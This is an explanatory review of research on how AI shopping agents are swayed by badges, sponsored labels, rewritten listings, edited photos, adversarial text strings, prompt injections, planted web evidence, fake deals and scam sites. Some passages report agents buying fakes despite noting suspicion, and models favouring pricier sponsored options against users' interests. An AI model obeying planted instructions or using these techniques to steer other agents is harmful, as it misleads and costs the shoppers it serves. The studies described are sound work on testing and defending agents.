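A badge may reflect something the shop knows about a product, but that cannot explain the size of the effects. On the same pages, the "Overall Pick" badge was worth more than three times as many rating stars to Gemini as to GPT-4.1, and the two models cannot both be right about how much the shop knows. The badge was also worth twice as much to GPT-4.1 in a JSON list as in a screenshot, although the format gives no information about how the shop chooses its picks. The endorsements in the audit name no expert or publication, yet "Recommended by audio experts" was enough for GPT-4o to accept a price nearly 20% higher. Even if a model is right to give an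 anonymous claim some weight, it is hard to see how one could be worth $26 on a $130 pair of headphones.

Buecheler and colleagues ran cleaner tests, in which they gave two products the same fact in different words so that only the wording could decide the choice. GPT-4o passed two of these tests, treating "25% of shoppers" as equal to "1 in 4 shoppers" and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 as equal to 9.6 out of 10. In both tests, the price-equivalent of the difference in wording was about zero in both product categories.

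GPT-4o failed the third test badly. "Nine in ten buyers keep it" and "one in ten buyers returns it" describe the same return rate, but GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% premium for headphones with the "keep" wording and still chose the coffee machine with that wording at a 26% premium. These premiums were as large as those it accepted for the strongest popularity claim, which at least contained some information.

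The wording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B or Jev. Jev failed a test that GPT-4o passed. At equal prices, it chose the headphones rated 4.8 out of 5 in only 21% of trials, apparently because it treated the equivalent rating of 9.6 out of 10 as better.

An agent that favours endorsed products is often reasoning sensibly, but one that favours them as strongly as GPT-4o does leaves its user paying for the seller's wording. The risk is greatest where users are least able to detect it, as with the "keep" sentence, which is true and would give a shopper who read both descriptions nothing to complain about.

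### What a sponsored placement buys

A seller who pays for an advertisement usually gets both a better position and a "Sponsored" label. ACES assigned positions and labels independently, so their effects can be separated. At a given position, all three models were less likely to choose a product with the label. When the models saw the page as a screenshot, the seller would have to cut the price by 8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for GPT-4.1 to offset the label's effect.

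Allouah and colleagues point out that advertising can still be worthwhile, since the better position may outweigh the credibility lost to the sponsored label. The table uses their published weights to check this. It takes a product with a 10% share in the bottom row of the page, or in last place in the JSON list, and moves it to the top row or to first place, without the label and then with it. The calculation assumes that the label carries the same penalty wherever the product appears.

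| Model and format | Better position, no label | Better position, "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, screenshot | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1, screenshot | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, JSON list | 45.3% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, JSON list | 24.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, JSON list | 14.1% | 12.7% |

When Claude is the buyer, the advertisement more than doubles the product's share in both the list and JSON formats. It has little effect with Gemini, and there were too few JSON trials with Gemini to show a reliable effect of the label or of first place. When GPT-4.1 reads a list, the advertisement halves the product's share.

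In the September 2025 rerun of the screenshot test, the label's weight for Claude was −0.330, down from −0.135. With those weights, the sponsored product in the top row would get 21.8%, so the advertisement would still help, but by less.

The table also leaves out what many advertisers mainly want, which is to get a product into results where it would not otherwise appear. Without the advertisement that product's share would be zero, so the placement is worth something even with GPT-4.1.

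The effect of a listing's position may depend on how much the agent reasons. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared field data on human shoppers with 7,000 sessions by agents built on five language models, run at different levels of reasoning effort. The agents inspected more listings than people did. They were still less likely to open listings further down, though this effect was smaller than in people, and they were least likely to open those in the middle. Position affected their final choices mostly at low reasoning effort. Allouah and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, so the position effects they found may be larger than those for an agent that reasons at length. If such an agent still penalises the sponsored label, sponsored placement is worse for sellers than the table suggests.

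The penalty can hurt the user as well. A "sponsored" label means that the seller paid for the placement, not that the product is worse. ACES assigned the labels at random, so they had no connection to product quality. Based on the JSON weights, GPT-4.1 would choose an unlabelled lamp over an identical sponsored one until the sponsored one cost roughly half as much. The exact discount is an extrapolation, but a user who wants the cheapest lamp would overpay even at much smaller discounts.

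Agents do not always resist advertising. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a flight-booking test of 23 language models by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington. The test put the platform's incentives in conflict with the user's interests, and 15 of the 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The most likely reason this differs from ACES is whom the agent serves. In ACES the model worked only for the shopper, and "Sponsored" was a mark on someone else's listing, whereas in the flight test the platform had a stake in the answer, and a model that discounts advertisements it reads may still promote sponsored options itself.

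## Descriptions and images written for the agent

A seller who cannot earn a platform's badge can still change the listing. Sellers can now use one language model to rework the text and pictures so that another is more likely to recommend the product. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after the search engine optimisation that websites use to rank higher in Google's results.

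### One rewrite in a simulated shop

Allouah and colleagues tested a simple version of GEO in ACES, repeating the same steps for each of their eight product categories and three shopping models:

1. The model shopped 200 times from a page of eight products. The researchers shuffled the positions each time and kept everything else fixed.
2. They picked one product at random from those the model had bought at least once.
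3. A second model, acting as the seller's adviser, received a screenshot of the page, the product's feature list and every product's selection share. It rewrote that one description to appeal to the shopping model, under orders not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords.
4. The shopping model shopped another 200 times from the page with the new description, in exactly the same shuffled orders.

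| Shopping model | Average change in share | Categories with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 pp | toilet paper +15.4 pp, iPhone cover +9.0 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 pp | mousepad +21.8 pp, office lamp +16.3 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 pp | iPhone cover +23.6 pp, toothpaste +9.0 pp |

The other 18 of the 24 combinations showed no statistically significant change. If the averages weight the eight categories equally, nearly all of each model's average gain comes from its two significant categories. The remaining six fell by about half a point on average for Claude and rose by about one point for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any one seller, who will probably gain little but might gain a lot.

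Some of the null results may be real gains that the experiment was too small to detect. With 200 trials on each side, a product that starts at 20% has to gain about 8 percentage points for the change to be statistically significant, and the smallest significant gain in the table is 9. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from steering, because the adviser had the feature list and could have added a true and useful fact that the old description left out.

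Unlike the adviser, real sellers rarely know their rivals' selection shares. But a seller can estimate them by building a copy of the shop and running a popular model in it, roughly as ACES does.

### Why the claim matters more than the wording

Buecheler and colleagues measured how much wording alone can affect a model's choices. They had a language model write twelve truthful versions of one full product description, all with the same facts and the same two cues, a strong popularity claim and a low-stock notice. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% for the weakest version to 8.0% for the strongest, or about $3 to $10 on a $130 product.

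Choosing a different claim has a much larger effect than rewording the same one. The popularity sentences in the same audit ranged from 0.7% to 21.4%, a range more than three times as wide as that of the rewrites. This is probably because GPT-4o treats a claim as evidence about the product, and rewording doesn't change that evidence. The twelve rewrites are weak evidence on their own, since they cover one product pair and one model.

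Filandrianos and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the same sales techniques both as a plain sentence and as a subtle rewrite. Three marketing experts wrote the sentences, which the researchers added to the end of a product's description. For the rewrites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded the whole description, producing about 50 versions per product on average. It also paraphrased the nine rival descriptions so that the target's style wouldn't make it stand out. The table shows how the popularity technique changed recommendation rates for ten coffee machines. Each average covers only the machines whose rate changed significantly, with their number in brackets.

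| Model | Plain sentence added | Description rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +25.9 pp (8) | +14.7 pp (3) |
| Llama 70B | +40.1 pp (9) | +18.8 pp (8) |
| Llama 405B | +33.0 pp (10) | +20.3 pp (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +25.3 pp (10) | +10.6 pp (5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +42.1 pp (8) | +9.8 pp (4) |
| Mistral Large 2 | +21.7 pp (6) | no significant change (0) |

The plain sentence had a larger effect than the rewrite on every model, and on more machines. Subtler persuasion seems to give a seller less influence, though it may be harder to spot.

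Other techniques were less dependable. Presenting the product in a short story raised Mistral's recommendation rate for seven cameras by an average of 14 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for seven cameras by 28. Popularity wording helped most when the model had initially ranked the product low. The larger Llama models were not clearly more or less susceptible than the small one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode on, the rewritten popularity claim still raised its recommendation rate for five machines by about 15 points.

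So a seller's best strategy is to find the right claim. Buecheler and colleagues estimated the price-equivalent of nine cues on five pairs of headphones, kept the best one and measured it again in fresh trials, where its price-equivalent was 13.3 points above the average of the nine. Anyone could run the same search for the price of the model calls.

The audit's "keep" and "return" sentences are an exception, because wording can matter a great deal when it changes which half of a fact the model reads. The twelve rewrites probably did not include a change like that.

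### Listings rewritten for a demanding shopper

These experiments used vague requests, whereas *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting product descriptions for detailed ones. The study turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable products into 13,746 requests, averaging about 59 words, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. In one request, a shopper wants a toaster that is clearly better than a $25 model, won't throw the toast on the floor and preferably looks nice.

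For each of 2,000 test requests, the researchers picked one of the ten listings at random and had a model rewrite it, with a one-sentence instruction to help the product rank higher. The rewriter was not given the request, since a seller cannot know what each shopper will ask for. A ranking model then sorted all ten listings twice, once with the old text and once with the new. The table shows the average number of places the listing gained for four of the seven rewriters.

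| Rewriter | GPT-5 ranks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks | Gemini 3 Flash ranks | DeepSeek V3.2 ranks | Llama 4 Maverick ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |

The best combination gained a little over one place out of ten, and the worst lost half a place. GPT-4.1, which Allouah and colleagues give as an example of a seller's adviser, mostly made rankings worse here, so a stronger adviser might have produced larger gains in ACES.

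Bagga and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite descriptions with fifteen sets of instructions based on common GEO advice, such as using an authoritative tone, technical vocabulary or the style of an advertisement. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence instruction. The best, which told GPT-4.1 to imitate the format of a language model's answers, gained 0.14 places. Longer descriptions did not rank noticeably higher than shorter ones.

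Automated search produced instructions that beat every rule of thumb by a wide margin. Bagga and colleagues tried an instruction on a batch of requests with several ranking models, had another model read the results and revise the instruction to help where it did worst without hurting where it did best, and then repeated the process. Searches that started from different rules of thumb ended with similar instructions, which also worked for other products and ranking models. One style of description may therefore suit most models, although no single place on the page suits them all.

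Bagga and colleagues argue that such gains reflect better content, as long as the ranking model is told to flag misleading listings. This is plausible for a badly written listing, but the experiment measured only the rewritten listing's rank, which can rise only if other listings fall. It did not check whether shoppers ended up with better products.

### Edited photographs

Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, ran a similar search on pictures. The study, whose lead researcher also led the ABxLab work, covered product photos, house exteriors, hotel interiors and synthetic portraits of job candidates, with 100 images of each. An image-editing model first received a simple instruction to keep the subject the same and make the picture more appealing. The researchers then refined the edits in three different ways. In the method they devised themselves:

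- Three runs of Gemini 3 Flash compare two versions of a picture and explain their preference.
- A language model uses the explanations to write new editing instructions for the losing version.
- The cycle continues until the judges split about evenly or 30 rounds have passed.

Nine vision-language models (models that read images as well as text) then chose between the original, the first edit and the refined version, two at a time. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first edit raised a picture's chance of selection by 20 to 40 percentage points over the original. Refining it with two of the three methods often added another 10 to 30 points. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in every search, but the edits also swayed models from other companies, so a seller would not need to know which model a shopper's agent runs on.

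People responded to the images in much the same way as agents. In an online experiment with 154 participants, they chose the original about 30% of the time, the first edit 56–62% and the refined version 62–68%. This suggests that using an agent does not protect shoppers from being swayed by better pictures.

The edits that worked are common in estate agents' brochures and on hotel websites. For houses they included twilight lighting, lusher gardens and less clutter, and for hotels plants, warm light and more luxurious furniture. For products they included a home setting, a person using the item and a view of what is inside. Some of these edits change what appears to be on offer, not just how it is presented. A guest who finds plainer furniture than the photo showed can fairly complain, and an agent that preferred the better-furnished room made a sensible choice based on a false image. Cherep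 and colleagues acknowledge that the line between changing the presentation and changing the apparent product is blurred, so part of the measured effect is a response to apparent quality.

The researchers condensed the successful edits into a standard instruction. It worked well for houses, hotels and portraits, but it did worse for products than asking for a more appealing picture. Products differ more from each other, so a seller may need to search for effective edits separately for each one.

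The effects could also be smaller on a real results page, where a better photograph in a poor position may do little for its seller. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and treated any choice that changed with the order as inconsistent. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred the first card in a screenshot so strongly that they could not measure the effect of an image cue.

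### From persuasion to attack

Early research on influencing AI recommenders relied more on technical attacks than on persuasive writing. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) added a string of text to one product in a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines. An algorithm built the string, which was unreadable to people, by trial and error, using access to the inner workings of an open model, Llama 2. When the user asked for an affordable machine, the model almost never recommended a $199 one without the string, but usually listed it first once the string was added.

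When the researchers shuffled the catalogue, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and changed nothing in nearly all the rest. For an $89 machine that usually came second, shuffling eliminated the benefit. Varying the catalogue order while the algorithm was searching produced strings that worked much better after shuffling.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tests attacks on live products, including the AI search engines Bing and Perplexity. These "preference manipulation attacks" put readable text on a web page to influence the model that retrieves it. The text mixes persuasion with prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model should only read). One attack made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. Others could make a search engine disfavor a competitor's site.

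Both methods leave evidence, because gibberish and stray instructions look odd in a product listing. Filandrianos and colleagues used ordinary sales language partly for that reason.

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) describes an attack in which a true listing leads an agent with a search tool to look something up, and the attacker has planted false information for the search to find. The false information makes the competing options seem unsafe, so an agent trying to protect its user marks them down. The attack uses no gibberish or instructions, and the listing breaks no platform's rules. It relies on agents looking up what they don't know and being careful about harm, which developers want them to do.

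The researchers tested eight commercial models from four companies on lists of seven beauty products, supplements, job postings or rental homes. They gave the models the planted material as if a web search had returned it, and measured how often the attacker's item reached the top two. The Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8) and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories. With GPT-5.4, the Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the planted material mostly didn't help the attacker's item, and sometimes lowered its ranking. The stronger model in each family was more likely to run the search, which makes it more exposed to planted material.

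Most of the models could tell that the material was fake when the researchers asked them directly, but they almost never mentioned manipulation while ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 raised it in at most 10% of its explanations, and in one case called the material fabricated but still promoted the item. Telling agents to distrust anything unfamiliar would not solve this, because the models were poor at distinguishing real new things from invented ones.

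Davidson and colleagues did not plant anything on the real web, so the study does not show how often a live search would find such pages. All 15 platforms they surveyed require sellers to be truthful about their own products, but none has a rule against content designed to steer an agent.

### Tool descriptions are advertisements too

Agents also choose which tools to use. A tool registry is a public directory in which each provider describes its own tool, and an agent that needs a tool reads the descriptions and calls whichever seems best. A shopping agent with access to several stores' search tools would choose among them before seeing any products.

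In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang of MIT measured how praise in a tool's description affects whether a model picks that tool. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, each saw two tools and had to call one. Wang added praise with no checkable claims to one description. Four kinds of praise together raised that tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. In three applications that Wang had held back for a final test, the gains were 35 and 31 points.

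Superlatives had the largest effect of any single kind of claim, at 31 points for nano and 39 for mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, had about the same effect. This is a disadvantage for honest providers, because doing the engineering work to make a specification true helps them no more than adding a superlative would.

Praise also led the models to pick tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, a task with a 300 MB file, nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the necessary region or language, however much praise it had.

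Wang then tested a fix on the registry's side, replacing the prose about capabilities and limits with structured fields. The table shows how often each model picked the tool that could do the job when the other tool's numeric limit was too small. The figures cover four applications for nano and two for mini.

| Format of the two listings | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, no praise | 84% | 100% |
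| Prose, praise on the inadequate tool | 49% | 79% |
| Fields, with the praise beside them | 75% | 75% |
| Fields only | 88% | 100% |

The fields helped nano mainly by reducing the effect of the praise, since it could already compare limits in prose when the descriptions contained no praise. For mini, only removing the praise helped. Wang recommends that registries list limits as fields, hide the sales text from agents and randomise the order, although nobody has tested a whole registry run that way. Someone would also have to verify the fields, or providers would exaggerate there instead.

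An earlier, less controlled round of Wang's experiments included larger models. All five models tested favoured sales copy over a neutral description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the sales copy 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 95%, where 50% would mean no preference. A "Sponsored" label cut that share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of the models but barely changed it for DeepSeek-V3. The drop is consistent with the penalty for sponsored products in ACES.

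The remedy would carry over only partly to shopping. Price, rating and dimensions fit easily into fields, but a sentence explaining that a sunscreen suits oily skin is both sales text and useful information. Removing all free text from a catalogue would protect agents from the seller's wording but make some of their choices worse.

### Paid placement on the open web

Sellers are already paying for this kind of influence. Tang, Wang and colleagues mapped one commercial GEO operation in China (*GEOHUNTER*, 2026). They bought two articles about a company they had made up, found the accounts that published them, and looked for the other clients those accounts were promoting. They then used each client's name to find more accounts. On three Chinese content platforms, they identified 1,985 accounts that had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

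The accounts have few human readers. On Bilibili, where the researchers have the fullest histories, the median account has nine followers. Many have names that sound like news outlets, and 68% of the core Bilibili accounts published a promotion as their first article. Nearly all the promotions of lesser-known brands were for ordinary goods and services such as health products, cosmetics and loans. The most common format is a ranked list that answers a shopper's question and puts the client first. Such lists grew from 16% of the core Bilibili accounts' promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search.

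Tang and colleagues then put shoppers' questions to nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. Of the pages the assistants cited, 4.5% came from accounts in the network. Including copies of the network's articles on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and including every page that named the client raised it to 20%. The 20% is an upper limit because it includes genuine coverage. Wenxin cited the network's accounts most, at 18% of the pages it cited, and often drew on Baidu's own publishing platform. ChatGPT cited no pages from those accounts.

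When asked a second set of questions, eight of the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. The clients' rate is high for lesser-known brands, but it doesn't show that the articles worked, because some clients would have appeared anyway and how often a client appeared was unrelated to how many articles it had bought. The assistants named the client almost every time in some categories and almost never in others.

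In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast on Chinese television showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a non-existent product as the best in its category within days. This is the clearest sign that such placement can work. Regulators then began a campaign against the practice, and the network adapted. Ranked lists fell from 50% of the core Bilibili accounts' promotions in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles titled as shoppers' questions became more common. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall.

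## False claims and fake deals

Sellers can also invent a star rating, a review count or an award, or advertise a price for goods they never intend to send, and an agent can rarely detect this. Catalogue search results list the rating and review count beside the title without identifying their source. Requesting more details returns more of the same record, and the store's own page contains whatever the seller wrote. A web search reaches outside sources, but Davidson and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant those too.

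People can't check a review count either, but a person who sees a $6 candle beside others at $24 or more may know from experience that something is wrong. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about online fraud, but it is unclear whether they apply it when choosing products.

Sellers would probably profit most from lying about a product's rating, because ratings were the only cue that worked consistently on the models in the Harvard Business Review study by Sabbah and Acar (2026). If Claude Sonnet 4 picks a product 10% of the time and the seller falsely raises its rating from 4.4 to 4.9 stars, the ACES weights suggest that its odds of selection would rise by a factor of exp(0.5 × 4.913) = 11.7, and its selection share would rise to 56%.

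### Nine models and a $6 candle

Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks tested a fake deal on 14 and 15 November 2026 and described the results in Search Engine Journal. Manic had nine AI models shop for six Christmas presents: a scented candle, slippers, a blanket, a skincare set, a Bluetooth speaker and an air fryer. Each present had ten invented listings, in the format Shopify uses to send products to agents. Eight were the same product with one difference each, such as a higher rating, a lower price, an award or a full refund. The ninth contained a note, hidden from people, telling AI models to choose it.

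The tenth product was the fake deal. It had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a fifth to a quarter as much as the others. For example, the fake candle cost $6 and had 39,000 reviews, while the other candles cost $24 to $40.

Each model could search the listings, ask the shopper a question and buy. The models made 6,156 shopping trips, 3,240 of which included the fake, and they bought it on 1,202 of those trips (37%). The table shows each model's rate over about 360 trips, using Manic's grouping of each company's models. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, gives the versions of the Opus and Haiku models.

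| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 0% | Claude Sonnet: 57% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 60% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol: 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra: 48% | GPT-6 Luna: 39% |

The order of the listings changed on every trip. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was listed anywhere else, so position still matters a good deal to models from late 2026. They bought it most often when the shopper asked for the best value.

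On the trips without the fake, the listing with a 4.9-star rating won 78% of purchases, while the one with a genuinely lower price won only 16%. This suggests that the fake's rating influenced the agents more than its price did. The experiment can't confirm that, because the fake combined the best rating, a huge review count and the lowest price.

Buying the $6 candle was probably a mistake. Suppose a candle is worth $30 to the shopper. The cheapest ordinary one costs $24 and leaves them $6 better off. If the $6 candle is real with probability p, buying it leaves them 30p − 6 dollars better off on average, which is more than $6 only if p is above 40%. That seems far too high for a listing with so many warning signs. The calculation also leaves out the harm of a present not arriving by Christmas and of a fraudster having the card number, although a single-use card would limit the second of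 these.

Still, nothing in the listings proved that the deal was fake. A perfect score from tens of thousands of buyers is hard to believe, because even if everyone else gives five stars, the average rounds to 5.0 only when at most one buyer in 80 gives one star. Yet Shopify's real catalogue included the steel water bottle with 5.0 stars from 447,221 reviews. An agent that refused every such listing would sometimes refuse a real product because of a database error. The price was a stronger warning sign, since the models could compare it with nine others.

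The test has other limits. The shops were invented, and no money changed hands. Manic called the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so the results don't include any checks that the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps might add. All six fakes followed the same pattern. Opus 5.5's zero out of 360 is strong evidence that it avoids deals like these (its true failure rate is very likely below 1%), but not that it would avoid a subtler fake, such as a 4.8-star candle at $17.

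### Hidden orders and false evidence

The hidden note was far less effective than the fake deal. Across all 6,156 trips, it led to 14 purchases, all by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Two other studies compare giving an agent orders with giving it false evidence.

In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues tested five manipulation tactics by changing businesses' descriptions of themselves. Three relied on false evidence: made-up awards and certificates, made-up popularity, and frightening claims about rivals. The other two were prompt injections, one a plain order to choose the business and the other a fake emergency warning against its competitors. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the manipulating business received.

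Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. In most cases, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the manipulator less than a third of their payments, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments. The false evidence also worked on them, especially made-up credentials and popularity on the two small models. Qwen3-14B, another open model, rarely paid a manipulator because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

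These results are from October 2025. The false claims were crude, with capital letters and slogans, which may be why Sonnet 4.5 ignored them while a later Sonnet bought over half of Manic's fake deals, which had false numbers in ordinary catalogue fields.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested planted web pages on 13 models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They asked 44 questions that called for a recommendation about health, finance, law or consumer technology. For each question, they replaced one or three of the ten Google results with planted pages, and counted an attack as successful if the final answer recommended the attacker's product. The table shows the success rates averaged over all the models.

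| What the attacker planted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Orders to the agent, hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| False facts, hidden in the same way | 2.4% |
| A false summary in the search results, above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages of different kinds that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A fake institution, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

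The models had largely learned to ignore hidden orders, but many accepted evidence that looked independent. In further tests by Chen and colleagues on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two separate sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating a single fake institution's page made no difference. A large review count may work similarly, since it represents thousands of seemingly independent opinions.

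The rates apply once the attacker has got the pages into the top results, which is a large part of the work. They also don't count partial influence. When the most elaborate attack failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases.

### Totals that don't add up

An agent can check some false claims without leaving the page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) introduces WebDecept, a tool that adds deceptive features to a working test shop. The researchers gave agents 45 shopping tasks that ran from finding a product to checkout, and combined each with seven deceptive patterns. These included pop-ups, banners, a link that secretly led elsewhere, an unrequested item in the cart, and a total 20% higher than it should have been.

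Each agent did everything twice, once with only a warning that websites may not be trustworthy and once with a set of rules. The rules included checking before paying that the cart held only what the user wanted and that the total matched the item prices plus shipping and tax. The table covers only runs that reached the deception. It gives the percentage in which the agent clicked the pop-up or went ahead with the purchase, first with the warning and then with the rules.

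| Model | Clicked a pop-up | Bought the unrequested item | Accepted the inflated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 11% | 100%, then 100% |
| GPT-4o | 53%, then 6% | 100%, then 14% | 100%, then 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62%, then 41% | 100%, then 27% | 100%, then 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58%, then 21% | 100%, then 19% | 100%, then 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100%, then 34% | 100%, then 26% | 100%, then 83% |

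GPT-5.1 hardly ever clicked pop-ups. But although checking the total takes only addition, it accepted the inflated total every time, even when its instructions told it to do the sum. It stopped more often when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct figure, so a dishonest shop would do better to overcharge a little. Manic's fakes, by contrast, were obvious and still won over a third of the purchases.

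With the rules, GPT-5.1 sometimes removed the unrequested item and then completed the purchase, although the rules only told it to stop. All five models followed the secretly altered link every time under the mild warning. The rules reduced this only for GPT-4o, which still followed the link in 84% of runs. A screenshot doesn't show where a link leads, but the page text the agents received did.

The agents often failed for unrelated reasons, so some of these percentages are based on few runs. With the mild warning, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed only 17% of its tasks in the two checkout tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

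### Shops that are fake from top to bottom

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models on working copies of 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages. Agents can use the copies without sending real money to fraudsters. The collection includes rentals, investment platforms and downloads as well as fake stores.

Many real scams become apparent only after payment, when the goods never arrive. To make the test fair, the researchers ensured that every site showed some sign of the fraud before the agent's last step. The terms on one rental site, for example, said that a deposit paid to a private owner would not count towards the rent, and an agent transferred $150 anyway. About half of the sites already contained such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest. Real scam sites may therefore be harder to spot than these.

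Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna took the final step, such as paying or handing over a password, on 11% of the scam sites, compared with 18% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% for Kimi K3 and 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash fell in between. The agents paid more readily than they gave away credentials or crypto wallet details. All six models completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites built in the same way.

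Haiku 5.5 was also in Manic's test, where it bought the fake 60% of the time. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the scam sites contained a sentence that revealed the fraud, while the only clue in the fake deals was their unlikely numbers.

ScamWorld starts with the agent already on the scam site, but assistants can also send shoppers to such sites. Podqi, a company that sells protection against counterfeits and so has a commercial interest in the problem, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands. According to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*, nearly 9% of the 6,795 answers referred to a risky site: 15% of Perplexity's, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that referred to one, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it.

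CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* puts the share at over 18%, perhaps because its figure covers a wider range of infringing and invalid sites. About half of the domains that Podqi flagged were inactive, so not every risky reference led to a working scam, but some did. Perplexity described us-stussy.com, a fake store, as the official site of the streetwear brand Stussy (the real address is stussy.com) and the best place to start for authentic clothes.

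### Suspicion that doesn't stop the purchase

In Manic's experiment, models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases (43%) they bought the fake anyway. That is no lower than the overall rate of 37%, though the comparison is rough because some models don't show their reasoning. Claude Sonnet, whose data all came from the listings, wrote just before buying a fake air fryer that "it could be a trap, but nothing in the data points to that".

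The models could also have asked the shopper. Across those 315 cases they asked ten questions, all about the size of the slippers.

Wu and colleagues measured the same gap on scam sites by sending the agents back to look around and judge whether each site was legitimate. The models recognised 88% to 100% of the scams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98%, although it had taken the final step on 35% of the same sites when it had a task to complete. In the run records, some agents noticed a suspicious condition and went ahead anyway, at times treating the user's original request as permission to accept whatever terms the site added.

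In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested whether models can resist bad advice. The three tasks were to find the best deal among four real classified listings for the same item while avoiding a real scam, to download a game without catching a virus, and to choose a safe repair for a piece of software. At each step, a second model, GPT-5, sent the agent a suggestion. GPT-5 had the right answer and was instructed either to help or to mislead the agent.

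On average, six models succeeded in about 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice. In the shopping tasks alone, bad advice lowered success by 46 percentage points. The samples were small, with ten shopping tasks, but the drop was large for all six models.

The researchers then had the models rate each suggestion before acting, from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). Bad suggestions averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54, so the models could generally tell them apart. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can judge suggestions but lack distrust, and suspect that training them to satisfy users made them too trusting.

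Their remedy gives this account some support. They wrote a program that asks the model, in separate conversations, what the advice proposes, how good that action is and what the model would do without advice. A formula then picks the action, so a persuasive message never reaches the part of the system that decides. This raised success under bad advice by 36 points on average, but it also lowered success under good advice by 17 points, which cancelled most of the 20 points that good advice had added.

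### Whether better models solve the problem

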